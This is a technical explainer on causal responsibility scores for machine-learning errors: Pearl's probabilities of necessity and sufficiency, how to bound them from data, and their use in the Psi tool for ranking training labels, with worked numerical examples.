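# Probability of sufficiency and other causal responsibility scores for explaining machine-learning errors

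## Counterfactual causes and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A causal responsibility score measures how far one input feature, or one training example, is responsible for a machine-learning model's mistake. The models are mostly classifiers, which learn from examples, each with recorded features and a label, to assign labels to new cases. Classifiers make mistakes, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it or labeling a car as an animal. Anyone who has to repair the model, or explain the decision to the rejected applicant, wants to know which feature or training examples led to it.

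The scores are based on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in a given case if some variable had been different. Lawyers and philosophers used counterfactuals long before computer scientists did, and machine-learning researchers took their best-known scores from a general theory of causation. The central quantities in that theory are the probabilities of necessity, of sufficiency, and of both together, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999, using lawsuits and epidemiology as his main examples.

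### Structural models, interventions and the but-for test

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) illustrates with a heated apartment. The first question is how likely the apartment is to be warm, given that one sees the heating on, and observed frequencies are enough to answer it. The second is how likely the apartment is to get warm if one turns the heating on, which an experiment can settle. The third is what the apartment would have been like had one kept the heating off, and answering it requires an account of how causes produce their effects.

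A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable is produced from others, with background variables fixed outside the model. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Pearl writes each equation as v = f(pa, u), where pa stands for the variables that directly influence v and u for the background factors. Once the background is fixed, every other value follows. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. Intervening on a variable therefore differs from observing it. Someone who finds a garden sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season, because the equation linking season to sprinkler no longer applies.

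Y(x) denotes the value that Y takes when an intervention sets X to x. A probability distribution over the background variables gives every counterfactual a probability, which Pearl computes in three steps. Abduction updates the distribution with the known facts of the actual case, action replaces the equation for X with X = x, and prediction solves the altered model for Y. Abduction makes the answer retrospective because the altered model uses the updated distribution.

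The simplest causal test built from these parts is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) describes the probabilistic version that courts use in tort law, where the defendant pays if it is more probable than not that the damage would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are present and each would have produced the outcome alone. In Pearl's firing-squad example, two perfect marksmen shoot a prisoner on the same order. If either had held fire, the other's bullet would still have killed him, so by the but-for test neither shot caused the death.

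In the literature on explaining AI systems, a "counterfactual explanation" usually means the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction. Finding one need not involve a causal model, so readers can confuse the term with counterfactuals in the causal sense. Carloni and colleagues use separate abbreviations for the two ideas.

### Two systems in which an error has causes

A machine-learning error is the outcome of two different causal systems, and a responsibility score means little unless the reader knows which system it describes.

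One system to which these causal definitions can be applied is the trained model itself. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats the input variables as causes that have no causes of their own, and the model's output as their effect. An intervention means feeding the model a different input, so the resulting claims are only about the model. For example, saying that low income caused a loan refusal describes how the model responds to the income field, but doesn't show how income affects people's ability to repay.

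The other system is the training procedure, whose data cause the model and therefore its errors. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) treats the training algorithm as the structural equation. The training labels are its input variables, and its output is whether the resulting classifier commits the error under investigation. An intervention means changing a label, retraining and checking the same test case. The mathematics is the same as for the finished model, but each counterfactual takes much more computation because it requires a new training run instead of one more evaluation.

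In both systems, the rest of the input is the background. The probabilities are taken over values of the other features when the candidate cause is one feature, and over the other labels when it is one label. The equation in both systems is also a program that anyone with access can run again, which is an advantage epidemiologists lack.

### Three probabilities

Let x stand for the presence of a candidate cause and x′ for its absence, and let y and y′ do the same for the outcome. Pearl's definitions are then:

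- Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(x′) = y′ | x, y ). Given that cause and outcome both occurred, this is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(x) = y | x′, y′ ). Given that neither occurred, this is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P( Y(x) = y and Y(x′) = y′ ). This is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

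PN is the but-for test expressed as a probability. PS is odder because it refers to situations in which the outcome to be explained did not happen. Pearl accepts this because producing an outcome means bringing it about where it was absent, so a test of the capacity to produce it has to start from its absence. In the firing squad example, one marksman's shot has PN = 0, because the prisoner would die anyway, and PS = 1, because the same shot would kill him on a day without an order.

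A struck match and oxygen are both necessary for a fire, so PN is 1 for each and cannot explain why people blame the match. PS can explain it because it is higher for the match. In a room without a fire, striking a match starts one if oxygen is present, which it nearly always is, while supplying oxygen starts one only if someone happens to be striking a match. By Pearl's calculation, the match's PS is approximately the probability that oxygen is present, and the oxygen's PS is approximately the probability that a match is struck.

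One identity ties the three quantities together:

PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

The proof divides the situations in which the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it into two groups. If the cause is present, so is the outcome, and the situation counts toward PN. If the cause is absent, so is the outcome, and the situation counts toward PS. Weighting PN by the probability that cause and outcome are both present, weighting PS by the probability that both are absent, and adding the results gives the formula. Under exogeneity (no confounding), two simpler relations also hold, PN = PNS / P(y | x) and PS = PNS / P(y′ | x′). *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows that these require a strong form of exogeneity, in which the pair of potential outcomes is jointly independent of whether the cause is present.

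Without knowledge of the mechanism, the frequencies from even a perfect experiment give only bounds on PN, PS and PNS. Pearl shows this with a bet on a fair coin. Suppose you bet heads and win. You would have lost if you had bet tails, so PN is 1; PS is also 1, and PNS is one half. Now suppose the bookmaker ignores the bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. You still win half the time whatever you bet, but all three probabilities are zero.

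PN and PS also depend on whether the mechanism involves chance. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) uses equations that may remain random even when every background variable is fixed. In the simplest case, with no hidden variables, PN = P(y′ | x′) and PS = P(y | x) under this account. A bet whose payout was purely random in this sense would have a PN and a PS of one half, whereas Pearl's two mechanisms give one or zero. When a training procedure shuffles data or starts from random weights, an analyst can either record the random seed as a background variable and hold it fixed, or treat the randomness as part of the mechanism.

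### One number under two names

For two-valued variables, the PS of x for y equals the PN of the opposite value x′ for the opposite outcome y′. The PS is P( Y(x) = y | x′, y′ ). The PN is the probability that y′ would not have occurred without x′, given that both occurred. Because each variable has only two values, "without x′" means with x, and "not y′" means y, so the PN is also P( Y(x) = y | x′, y′ ).

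Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) state in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) for a factor is the probability of sufficiency (PS) of the negated factor for the alternative outcome. In a lending model, the PN of low income for a refusal is the PS of high income for an approval. The "sufficiency" of a correction in one paper and the "necessity" of a fault in another may therefore be the same quantity, and the only safe way to compare them is to check which facts each is conditioned on.

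This duality negates both cause and outcome without swapping them. It differs from the rule in ordinary logic that if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. That rule does not hold for causes, since a fire needs oxygen but does not produce it.

### Three neighbours and a wrong prediction

Suppose a classifier gives each new case the majority label of its three nearest training examples. For one test case, all three neighbours are labelled "positive", so the classifier wrongly predicts positive.

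Flipping any one of the three labels leaves two positives, so the prediction does not change. Under the but-for test, no single label is therefore a cause of the error, even though the three together clearly produced it.

Computing PN and PS requires a distribution over alternative worlds. Here, each of the three labels is reversed independently with probability 0.1. For the first neighbour, x means "its label is positive" and y means "the prediction is positive, and so wrong". Whether changing this neighbour's label changes the prediction then depends on the other two labels.

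| Other two labels | Probability | Prediction if the first label is positive | Prediction if the first label is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.81 | wrong | wrong |
| One positive, one negative | 0.18 | wrong | right |
| Both negative | 0.01 | right | right |

Only in the middle row does the first label decide the matter, so PNS = 0.18.

PS conditions on the worlds in which the first label is negative and the prediction is right. In these worlds the other two labels fall in the lower two rows, whose probabilities sum to 0.19. Making the first label positive makes the prediction wrong only in the middle row, so PS = 0.18/0.19, or about 0.95. PN conditions on the worlds in which the first label is positive and the prediction is wrong. These correspond to the upper two rows, whose probabilities sum to 0.99. Making the first label negative corrects the prediction only in the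 middle row, so PN = 0.18/0.99, or about 0.18. These values satisfy the identity. The PN situation has probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, the PS situation has probability 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, and 0.891 × 0.18/0.99 + 0.019 × 0.18/0.19 = 0.162 + 0.018 = 0.18. By symmetry, the other two labels have the same values.

The two scores have the same numerator but differ by a factor of five because their denominators are the probabilities of very different sets of worlds. When the prediction is wrong, the other two labels are usually both positive and would have decided the vote without the first. When the first label is negative and the prediction is right, the wrong side is nearly always one vote short, so making that label positive would reverse the prediction. If r is the probability of reversal, PS is 2(1 − r)/(2 − r) and PN is 2r/(1 + r). The rarer label changes are assumed to be, the closer PS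 gets to 1, which marks each label as a cause, and the closer PN gets to 0, which is the but-for verdict.

By the duality, PN is the figure closest to a repair rate, the chance that correcting the label would fix the prediction. The 0.95 is easy to misread as this rate. If we know only that the first label is positive and the prediction is wrong, reversing that label fixes the prediction in 18 per cent of such worlds. If we also know that the other two labels are positive, reversing the first never fixes it. Pearl's definition of PN allows such extra evidence, which here lowers the value to zero.

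PS and PN also depend heavily on the distribution. Suppose the labels change together, as they might if one faulty script had written all three, so that all are reversed with probability 0.1 and otherwise none is. Each label is still positive nine times in ten, but the vote is now always unanimous. No single label ever decides it, so PS and PN are both zero, although the classifier, the recorded labels and the error are the same as before.

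The definitions of these terms also vary across the literature. Watson and colleagues define the probability of sufficiency as the share of cases with the factor that show the outcome, and the probability of necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that show the factor. Over the original alternative worlds, these measures would be 0.99 and about 0.92 for the first label. Both are legitimate and comparable to a classifier's precision and recall, but they differ from Pearl's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity.

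### Four views of what the score should be

Zero, 0.18 and 0.95 are each the correct answer to a different question about the first neighbour. Researchers disagree about which question an explanation of an error should answer.

One view treats responsibility as a probability over alternative worlds. Chakarov and colleagues use elections to argue for PS. In a vote of 56 to 45, no single ballot is decisive, yet everyone on the winning side contributed, as we can see by imagining other ways the rest might have voted. The approach also gives degrees of responsibility, since California, with 55 electoral votes, decides a presidential election in more of the imagined worlds than Wyoming does with 3. On this view, the 0.95 is informative precisely because the but-for test identifies no cause.

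Theorists of actual causation, who study what caused an outcome in a particular case, reply that the error happened once, through one causal path. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, distinguish whether X tends to cause Y from whether X contributed in the particular case, and they criticize PN and PS for ignoring which causal path was active. Pearl recognized this problem in 1999. He describes a lamp that either of two switches can turn on, wired so that turning on the first disconnects the second. When both are on, only the first lights the lamp, but PN and PS don't capture this because they depend on the overall relation between switches and light, which is symmetric. The usual remedy is to hold some variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. A related measure, the degree of responsibility,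 is lower when more other changes are needed to make the candidate decisive.

A developer about to edit a dataset needs to predict how the model will behave if an example is removed, reweighted or relabelled. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) accordingly defines influence as the change in a specified behaviour of the model under a specified intervention and a specified counterfactual training process. Two methods may rank examples differently because they were built for different specifications, in which case their disagreement is not evidence that either has failed. Influence functions estimate such effects from derivatives. For a developer who plans to flip one of the three labels, the correct prediction is that nothing will change, and a PS of 0.95 is irrelevant.

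Sceptics doubt that any of these numbers identifies a cause. In the 1990s the statistician Philip Dawid objected to treating counterfactuals as jointly distributed variables, since nobody can observe what happens both with and without a treatment, and Watson and Beckers still list his doubts among the open criticisms. The objection is much weaker for a deterministic model, which one can run twice to observe both outcomes. The choice of worlds is harder to defend. Rerunning the classifier shows what each set of labels would yield, but not whether labels go wrong one at a time or together, and in the three-neighbour case that assumption alone changes PS from 0.95 to zero.

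## Estimating the probabilities from data or by rerunning the model

Suppose a team takes a large set of test photographs, blurs about half of them at random, and runs a classifier on them all. The classifier errs on 30 per cent of the blurred images and 10 per cent of the sharp ones. Because the blurring was random, there is no confounding, and blur raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. The team still doesn't know how many of the errors on blurred images would have been avoided without the blur, because it ran the classifier on each image only once, either blurred or sharp.

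A larger sample would not help. Each image belongs to one of four types, depending on whether the classifier would misclassify it in each condition, and very different mixtures of these types can produce the same two error rates.

| Type of image | Share if blur rescues no image | Share if blur rescues as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only when blurred (blur spoils it) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wrong only when sharp (blur rescues it) | 0 | 0.10 |
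| Wrong either way | 0.10 | 0 |
| Right either way | 0.70 | 0.60 |

PNS is the share of images that the model gets right when sharp and wrong when blurred. It exceeds the share with the reverse pattern by 0.20, the difference between the two error rates, so it lies between 0.20 and 0.30. Random blurring makes the blurred and sharp groups alike, so PN is PNS divided by 0.30, the error rate on blurred images, and PS is PNS divided by 0.90, the accuracy on sharp images. PN therefore lies between 0.67 and 1, which means that up to a third of the errors on blurred images might have happened without the blur. PS lies between 0.22 and 0.33.

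### Bounds from a linear programme

Photographs that arrive blurred are rarely a random sample. Many come from dim rooms, where a classifier may fail for other reasons. To cover such confounded cases, Tian and Pearl split each of the four types by whether the cause is in fact present. This gives eight unknown shares, p_ijk, where i is 1 if the outcome would occur with the cause, j is 1 if it would occur without the cause, and k is 1 if the cause is present. The three probabilities are then simple sums and ratios:

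- PNS = p₁₀₁ + p₁₀₀
- PN = p₁₀₁ / P(x, y)
- PS = p₁₀₀ / P(x′, y′)

The shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. Observed frequencies restrict them further. For example, p₁₁₁ + p₁₀₁ must equal P(x, y), the frequency with which cause and outcome occur together. An experiment adds two more equations. Let E₁ be the outcome rate when the experimenter gives every case the cause, and E₀ the rate when no case gets it. E₁ is the sum of the four shares with i = 1, and E₀ the sum of the four with j = 1. Everything here is linear, so a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, finds the lowest and highest values that the data allow. With both observational and experimental data, the results are:

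- max{0, E₁ − E₀, P(y) − E₀, E₁ − P(y)} ≤ PNS ≤ min{E₁, 1 − E₀, P(x, y) + P(x′, y′), E₁ − E₀ + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y)}
- max{0, (P(y) − E₀) / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, (1 − E₀ − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y)}
- max{0, (E₁ − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, (E₁ − P(x, y)) / P(x′, y′)}

These bounds are sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires a further assumption. With observational data alone, PN and PS could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same is true with experimental data alone if the cause may be confounded in the cases at issue.

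Combining experimental and observational data can sometimes determine PN exactly. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Among patients who decided for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users died and 28 in 1,000 non-users. With equal numbers of users and non-users, P(y) is 0.015 and P(x, y) is 0.001, so the lower bound on PN is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Sampling error aside, the drug certainly killed the patient, although the trial figures alone would suggest a probability of only 0.125. The bound reaches 1 because, in these invented data, all the patients who would have died without the drug had chosen not to take it.

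Confounding can also make the lower bound on PN too high. If half the photographs users upload are blurred, and the classifier errs on 40 per cent of these and 6 per cent of the rest, then assuming the blur was assigned at random gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.06/0.40 = 0.85. If the experiment still gives error rates of 0.30 with blur and 0.10 without, the correct lower bound is (0.23 − 0.10)/0.20 = 0.65.

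### Assuming that the cause never prevents the outcome

Monotonicity sets the share of rescued images to zero. Tian and Pearl prove that, with both kinds of data, all three intervals then shrink to single values, which are the lower bounds:

- PNS = E₁ − E₀
- PN = (P(y) − E₀) / P(x, y)
- PS = (E₁ − P(y)) / P(x′, y′)

If the cause is also exogenous, ordinary error rates are enough to estimate all three probabilities. PN becomes 1 − P(y | x′)/P(y | x), which epidemiologists call the excess-risk ratio, and the blurred images have PNS = 0.20, PN = 0.67 and PS = 0.22. Without monotonicity, the excess-risk ratio is still a lower bound on PN. Courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. Without confounding, this test is conservative, because a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least one half.

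Blur might correct the model's prediction on some images, for instance by hiding a misleading texture, and this would violate monotonicity. Tian and Pearl give a partial test of monotonicity, which requires E₀ ≤ P(y) ≤ E₁. But in a purely randomised experiment P(y) is an average of E₀ and E₁, the two experimental error rates, so the test passes whenever the cause raises the error rate at all.

A more cautious analyst can allow a few exceptions by capping the share of cases in which the cause prevents the outcome, as Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl proposed in 2023. If blur prevents an error in at most 2 per cent of images, PNS lies between 0.20 and 0.22, PN between 0.67 and 0.73, and PS between 0.22 and 0.24. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, extend this idea to causes with several levels,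 such as degrees of blur, and outcomes with ordered grades, such as degrees of error. Analysts may limit how often the outcome moves the wrong way, how far it moves, or both, adding each limit to the linear programme as a constraint.

One example uses a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to regular classes, regular classes with a teacher's aide, or small classes. The aim is to estimate the share of pupils who would score in the bottom quarter in either kind of regular class but above it in a small one. Without assuming monotonicity, the share lies between 0 and 26.1 per cent. If at most 5 per cent of pupils would do worse with an aide than without, and at most 5 per cent would do worse in a small class than with an aide, the range narrows to between 1.4 and 11.4 per cent. If no pupil would do worse in either comparison, the share is 6.4 per cent.

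Exogeneity matters even more when nobody ran an experiment. Hashimoto and colleagues use a Portuguese school dataset to estimate how often studying more than ten hours a week was necessary for a top grade. If they assume only exogeneity, the estimate ranges from 20.3 to 99.7 per cent. Adding the strictest monotonicity assumption narrows it to 57.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19.2 to 74.0. When they drop exogeneity, every interval runs from 0 to 100 per cent, whichever monotonicity assumption they keep.

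Monotonicity has a similar effect on outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as a classifier's loss. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) considers a version of PN with two thresholds, where the outcome exceeded the higher threshold but would have fallen below the lower one without the cause. Monotonicity can reduce the upper bound on this probability but doesn't change the lower bound.

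### Records of the steps in between

Many systems work in stages, such as when a detector crops a photograph before a second model names the object, and a log may keep the intermediate result. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, derive the bounds when every step is recorded. In their simplest example, a cause X affects an intermediate event M, which affects the outcome Y. M occurs in 60 per cent of cases with X and 30 per cent without X, and Y occurs in 80 per cent of cases with M and 20 per cent without M. In the case being explained, X, M and Y all occurred.

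Without X, M would still have occurred with probability at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Without M, Y would still have occurred with probability at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. So without X, Y would still have occurred with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which means that removing X would have prevented Y with probability at least 0.375. The frequencies of X and Y alone give a lower bound of 0.32, so the log raises it only modestly, and the upper bound stays at 1. Assuming monotonicity helps more. In a five-variable example, Zhou and Sun report that it narrows the interval from 0.200–1.000 to 0.200–0.452. All these bounds assume that the background factors behind different steps are independent, which would fail if, say, dim light disturbed both the detector and the second model.

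### Groups with too few cases

An average over all photographs may be a poor estimate for night-time photographs of cyclists, but narrower groups have fewer records. Two papers from 2025 train models on groups with many records to predict the bounds on PNS for groups with few.

In *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, Wang and Li (2025) simulate a population with 15 visible yes-or-no attributes, which define 32,768 groups. They generate 50 million experimental and 50 million observational records, but only about 2,000 groups have the required 1,300 records of each kind. A small neural network trained on those groups predicts the lower bound with a mean absolute error of 0.0225 and the upper bound with an error of 0.0247. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has much larger errors of 0.0919 and 0.1242.

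Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use far less data in *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*. Their ten attributes give 1,024 complete profiles. They also train on partial profiles, which leave some attributes open and raise the number of possible training groups to 59,049. The table gives their mean absolute errors on complete profiles, for the lower and then the upper bound, with 200,000 records of each kind.

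| Simulated causal structure | Direct calculation | Network trained on complete profiles | Network trained on partial profiles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.155 / 0.189 | 0.020 / 0.023 | 0.022 / 0.022 |
| Covariate | 0.175 / 0.183 | 0.043 / 0.063 | 0.026 / 0.038 |
| Confounder | 0.183 / 0.195 | 0.028 / 0.069 | 0.025 / 0.043 |
| Mediator | 0.184 / 0.187 | 0.050 / 0.061 | 0.043 / 0.037 |

For one rare profile, the true bounds are 0.22 and 0.27. Direct calculation gives 1.00 for both, while the network trained on partial profiles predicts 0.20 and 0.29.

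The comparison somewhat favors the networks because direct calculation is a weak baseline, treating frequencies from a handful of records as exact. Wang and colleagues also choose the minimum group size for each method that gives the smallest error against the true bounds, which they acknowledge are generally unavailable for real data. Both papers use only simulated populations. The errors are for the bounds, so even a perfect prediction would give only a range for PNS.

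### Running the system again

The team can run the classifier on both the blurred and the sharp version of each image. Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs the classifier gets 240 wrong only when blurred, 40 wrong only when sharp and 60 wrong either way. The error rates are 30 and 10 per cent as before, but PNS can now be counted directly. It is 0.24, which makes PN 0.80 and PS 0.27. The team does not need to assume monotonicity, which is false here because blurring corrects the classifier's error on 40 images.

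The same holds for any deterministic model or training run. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers treats this as generally accepted for language models set to behave deterministically. Such a model is a function from prompts to outputs, so running it on another prompt shows what it would have produced. Tian and Pearl require that background conditions stay the same between the original case and the change if their bounds are to be used for decisions. Rerunning a model can meet this condition because a developer can keep its weights exactly as they were, whereas a patient or an economy changes over time.

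The PN of 0.80 applies only to those 1,000 photographs and that blurring filter, and another archive could give a quite different figure. The team must also be able to construct the alternative input. Blurring a sharp photograph is easy, but a photograph that arrived blurred has no sharp original, and a sharpening program can only estimate what a steadier camera would have recorded. PN concerns photographs that arrived blurred, so outside the experiment it is harder to simulate than PS.

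Another difficulty is that features can affect one another. If a loan applicant had earned more, they would probably also have had larger savings and less debt. Working out what the lender would have decided in that case requires equations for how income affects the other fields, which rerunning the lending model cannot provide.

### Mechanisms that stay random

Two runs of the same program on the same input can also differ, for instance when a language model draws its words at random. Fixing the random seed makes the program deterministic. Beckers argues that if the draws instead count as truly random, a fresh run on the changed input is a fair sample of what might have happened.

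With no hidden variables, the formulas of Watson and Beckers for truly random mechanisms set PN equal to the accuracy on sharp images, 0.90, and PS equal to the error rate on blurred ones, 0.30. PNS is the product of the two, 0.27, and all three values lie inside the earlier intervals. Under these formulas, the actual result gives no information about what would happen in the other condition, so an image that the classifier misread when blurred has the same 90 per cent chance of being read correctly when sharp as any other image.

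This is implausible for a classifier, since some photographs are harder to classify than others. The formulas require the causal model to include every cause of the outcome. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that people can establish this for systems they have built themselves, including AI systems. But the causes of a classifier's output include every pixel, and once the pixels are fixed, an ordinary classifier has no randomness. If blur is the only recorded cause, the content of the photograph is a hidden variable, and the exact values of 0.90 and 0.30 no longer follow.

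Watson and Beckers prove that, once hidden variables are allowed, random and deterministic mechanisms can produce exactly the same joint distributions of the cause and the two potential outcomes. Given any random model, one can build a deterministic one with a background variable that has eight values, one for each of Tian and Pearl's eight shares, and assign each value the probability that the random model gives that share. Conversely, a deterministic model is a random one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Every bound that rests on the data alone therefore applies unchanged to random mechanisms.

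Random mechanisms allow new assumptions that can narrow the bounds. PNS can equal its lower bound of 0.20 only if blur never corrects an error, and its upper bound of 0.30 only if the model never gets the same image wrong both with and without blur. Suppose that every image has at least a 5 per cent chance of each result in each condition, which Watson and Beckers call a margin condition. Both of these must then sometimes happen, which rules out the two extremes and puts PNS between 0.24 and 0.28 and PN between 0.79 and 0.94. Their stochastic monotonicity is weaker than the classical kind, since it requires only that the cause never lowers the probability of the outcome in any hidden state. For the blurred images, it leaves the lower bounds unchanged and reduces the upper bounds slightly, to 0.29 for PNS and 0.96 for PN. A third assumption, soft exogeneity, limits how far hidden factors can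 shift the probability that the cause is present.

They test the margin condition on a model fitted to census records, with education as the cause, income as the outcome and age hidden from the analysis. At the true margin of about 0.12, all three intervals shrink to about a fifth of their original width. The interval for PN was 0.344 wide and is now 0.069, while the one for PS narrows from 0.190 to 0.034 and the one for PNS from 0.161 to 0.030. They call that margin optimistic because real people differ in more ways than whether they are over 45, and finer hidden differences push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. In a second model, fitted to a trial of a job-search programme, soft exogeneity cuts the widths by about 40 per cent.

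If the assumed margin is too large, the narrower interval may exclude the true value. The data can show only that some model fits the assumption, and the true model may still violate it. A trained classifier that always gives the same image the same label violates every positive margin. A positive margin is more plausible when training is repeated with fresh random seeds, because the same data can then yield one classifier that makes a given error and another that does not.

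## Responsibility of a training label as a probability of sufficiency

Chakarov and colleagues treat training labels as causes of a classifier's errors. Their tool, Psi, takes one or more misclassified test cases and ranks the training labels by their probability of sufficiency (PS) for the mistake. The candidate cause is the label as recorded in the dataset, whether right or wrong. Its PS is the probability that restoring the recorded label would cause the mistake, given that the label was different and the mistake absent.

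### Mistakes that rest on several labels

In the motivating example, a developer named Alice trains a classifier to tell vehicles from animals. Her data-collection script has labelled all five cars in the training set as animals, and the classifier then misclassifies a small car in the test set as an animal. In an ordinary program she would trace the fault back from the wrong output, but here the output depends on learned weights, which depend on every training example. She tries flipping one label and retraining, but no single flip changes the prediction. Flipping several car labels together does change it, but even twenty labels have over a million subsets, and each subset needs its own training run.

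The probability of sufficiency scores each label individually without assuming that the label alone determines the outcome. The other labels vary from world to world, and in some worlds enough of the other cars are already labeled correctly that correcting the remaining one decides the outcome. Chakarov and colleagues also considered the formal definition of an actual cause. They did not use it because checking it can require testing exponentially many alternatives, and because it gives only a yes-or-no result, while debugging requires a ranking.

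Later work supports the complaint about single flips. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) studied ensembles of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They ranked training examples by their influence on one test prediction, removed the top 0.1 to 2 per cent, retrained, and measured how much worse the prediction became. Leaving out each example in turn identifies the single most influential one by definition, but removing the group ranked highest by this method worsened the prediction only slightly more than removing a random group.

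At least for simple models, it is feasible to search directly for groups of training labels whose joint reversal changes a prediction. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) look for the smallest such group. They estimate how far each reversal would move the predicted probability, sort the labels by that estimate, and add up the estimates until the total is enough to cross the decision threshold. For logistic regression this takes a fraction of a second per test case, but the estimates are rough. When they reversed the labels they had found and retrained the model, the prediction changed in 51 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The method also returns only one set, whereas the probability of sufficiency averages over the possible repairs, which may number in the thousands.

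### Psi's program, line by line

Chakarov and colleagues write the score as a probabilistic program, which is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One draws a value at random, and the other discards every run that fails a condition. For label i the program does the following:

1. Draw a complete set of training labels from a prior distribution.
2. Discard the draw unless label i differs from its recorded value.
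3. Train a classifier on the drawn labels.
4. Discard the draw unless this classifier avoids the mistake.
5. Put label i back to its recorded value and leave the other drawn labels alone.
6. Train again.
7. Return 1 if the mistake is back and 0 if it is not.

The PS of label i is the average of the returned values. Lines 2 and 4 check the two facts that PS is conditioned on, and line 5 is the intervention. In the three-neighbour example, 19 of every 1,000 draws pass both checks and the mistake returns in 18 of them, so the PS is again 0.95.

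The mistake can be any yes-or-no property of the trained classifier, such as one misclassified test case, a condition on the total number of errors, or several misclassifications together. If Alice enters three misclassified cars as one joint mistake, the mistake is absent when the classifier gets at least one of them right, and line 7 returns 1 only if all three are wrong again.

This program is far too slow to run as written because there are too many possible label sets, each label needs its own batch of draws, and each draw that passes the checks needs two training runs. Psi addresses each of these problems.

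To cope with the number of label sets, Chakarov and colleagues assume that few labels are wrong. They sample from a prior heavily biased toward the recorded labels, so a label set's probability falls quickly as more labels change. This keeps the sampler away from scrambled datasets, but it also means that most draws are discarded. The recorded labels produce the mistake, so most label sets close to them produce it too, and line 4 rejects those sets. With three neighbours, only 28 of 1,000 draws avoid the mistake. If a mistake goes away only when five particular labels all change, each with probability 0.1, one draw in 100,000 is usable. Sampling therefore gets harder as removing a mistake requires more labels to change together, and the method was motivated by mistakes of this kind.

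The prior also includes an assumption about how labels go wrong. When the three neighbours' labels could change only together, their PS fell to zero. Alice's script mislabelled all the cars, and without the fault it would have mislabelled none, so under a prior that reflected this, every car's PS would presumably fall to zero too. Psi can find the cars only if its prior lets labels change separately, which is not how the fault arose. In this example, the prior works better as a way to search through possible repairs than as a set of beliefs about the labels, which is how Chakarov and colleagues present it.

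A faster program moves the check in line 2 to after line 4. Drawing labels, training, and checking for the mistake then no longer involve label i, so one batch serves every label in the training set. For each label that differs from its recorded value in a surviving draw, the program restores that value, retrains, and reports whether the mistake recurs. It returns 0 for the other labels.

### The faster program computes a different probability

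Chakarov and colleagues call the two programs equivalent, but that final 0 changes the result. The first program discards worlds in which label i kept its recorded value, while the second keeps them and counts each as a failure. What it computes is the probability that the mistake would occur with label i at its recorded value, given only that the mistake is absent:

PE = P( Y(x) = y | y′ )

In epidemiology, Pearl's probability of enablement (PE) measures the danger of an exposure to everyone who is healthy, including people already exposed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) covers only healthy people who were not exposed. Someone who was exposed and stayed healthy therefore counts in PE as evidence that the exposure is harmless, but is excluded from PS. PE equals PS · P(x′ | y′), so it can never be larger than PS.

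In the three-neighbour example, 28 of 1,000 draws avoid the mistake. In 18 of these, the first label is negative and restoring it brings the mistake back. Enablement is therefore 0.018/0.028, or about 0.64, compared with a PS of 0.95.

The gap between PS and enablement can be much wider. Suppose a mistake depends on 200 similar labels and disappears if any ten of them change. As the assumed rate of label changes approaches zero, nearly all the worlds without the mistake have exactly ten changes, and all ten are needed to remove it. The PS of every label therefore approaches 1. But a given label is among the ten in only one in twenty of these worlds, so its enablement approaches 0.05.

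Does this matter for a tool whose output is a ranking? Under fairly natural conditions it does not. Let every label change independently with the same probability ε, and suppose the classifier behaves like a weighted vote. Write q for the probability that the mistake is absent and d for the probability that the other labels leave label i decisive. Then

- PE = εd / q
- PS = d / (q + (1 − ε)d)

PS and enablement both rise with d, so they rank the labels in the same order, but their values mean different things. In one test, relabelling began to do harm once it reached labels scoring below 0.28. If the faster program produced those scores, 0.28 is a cut-off for enablement rather than PS.

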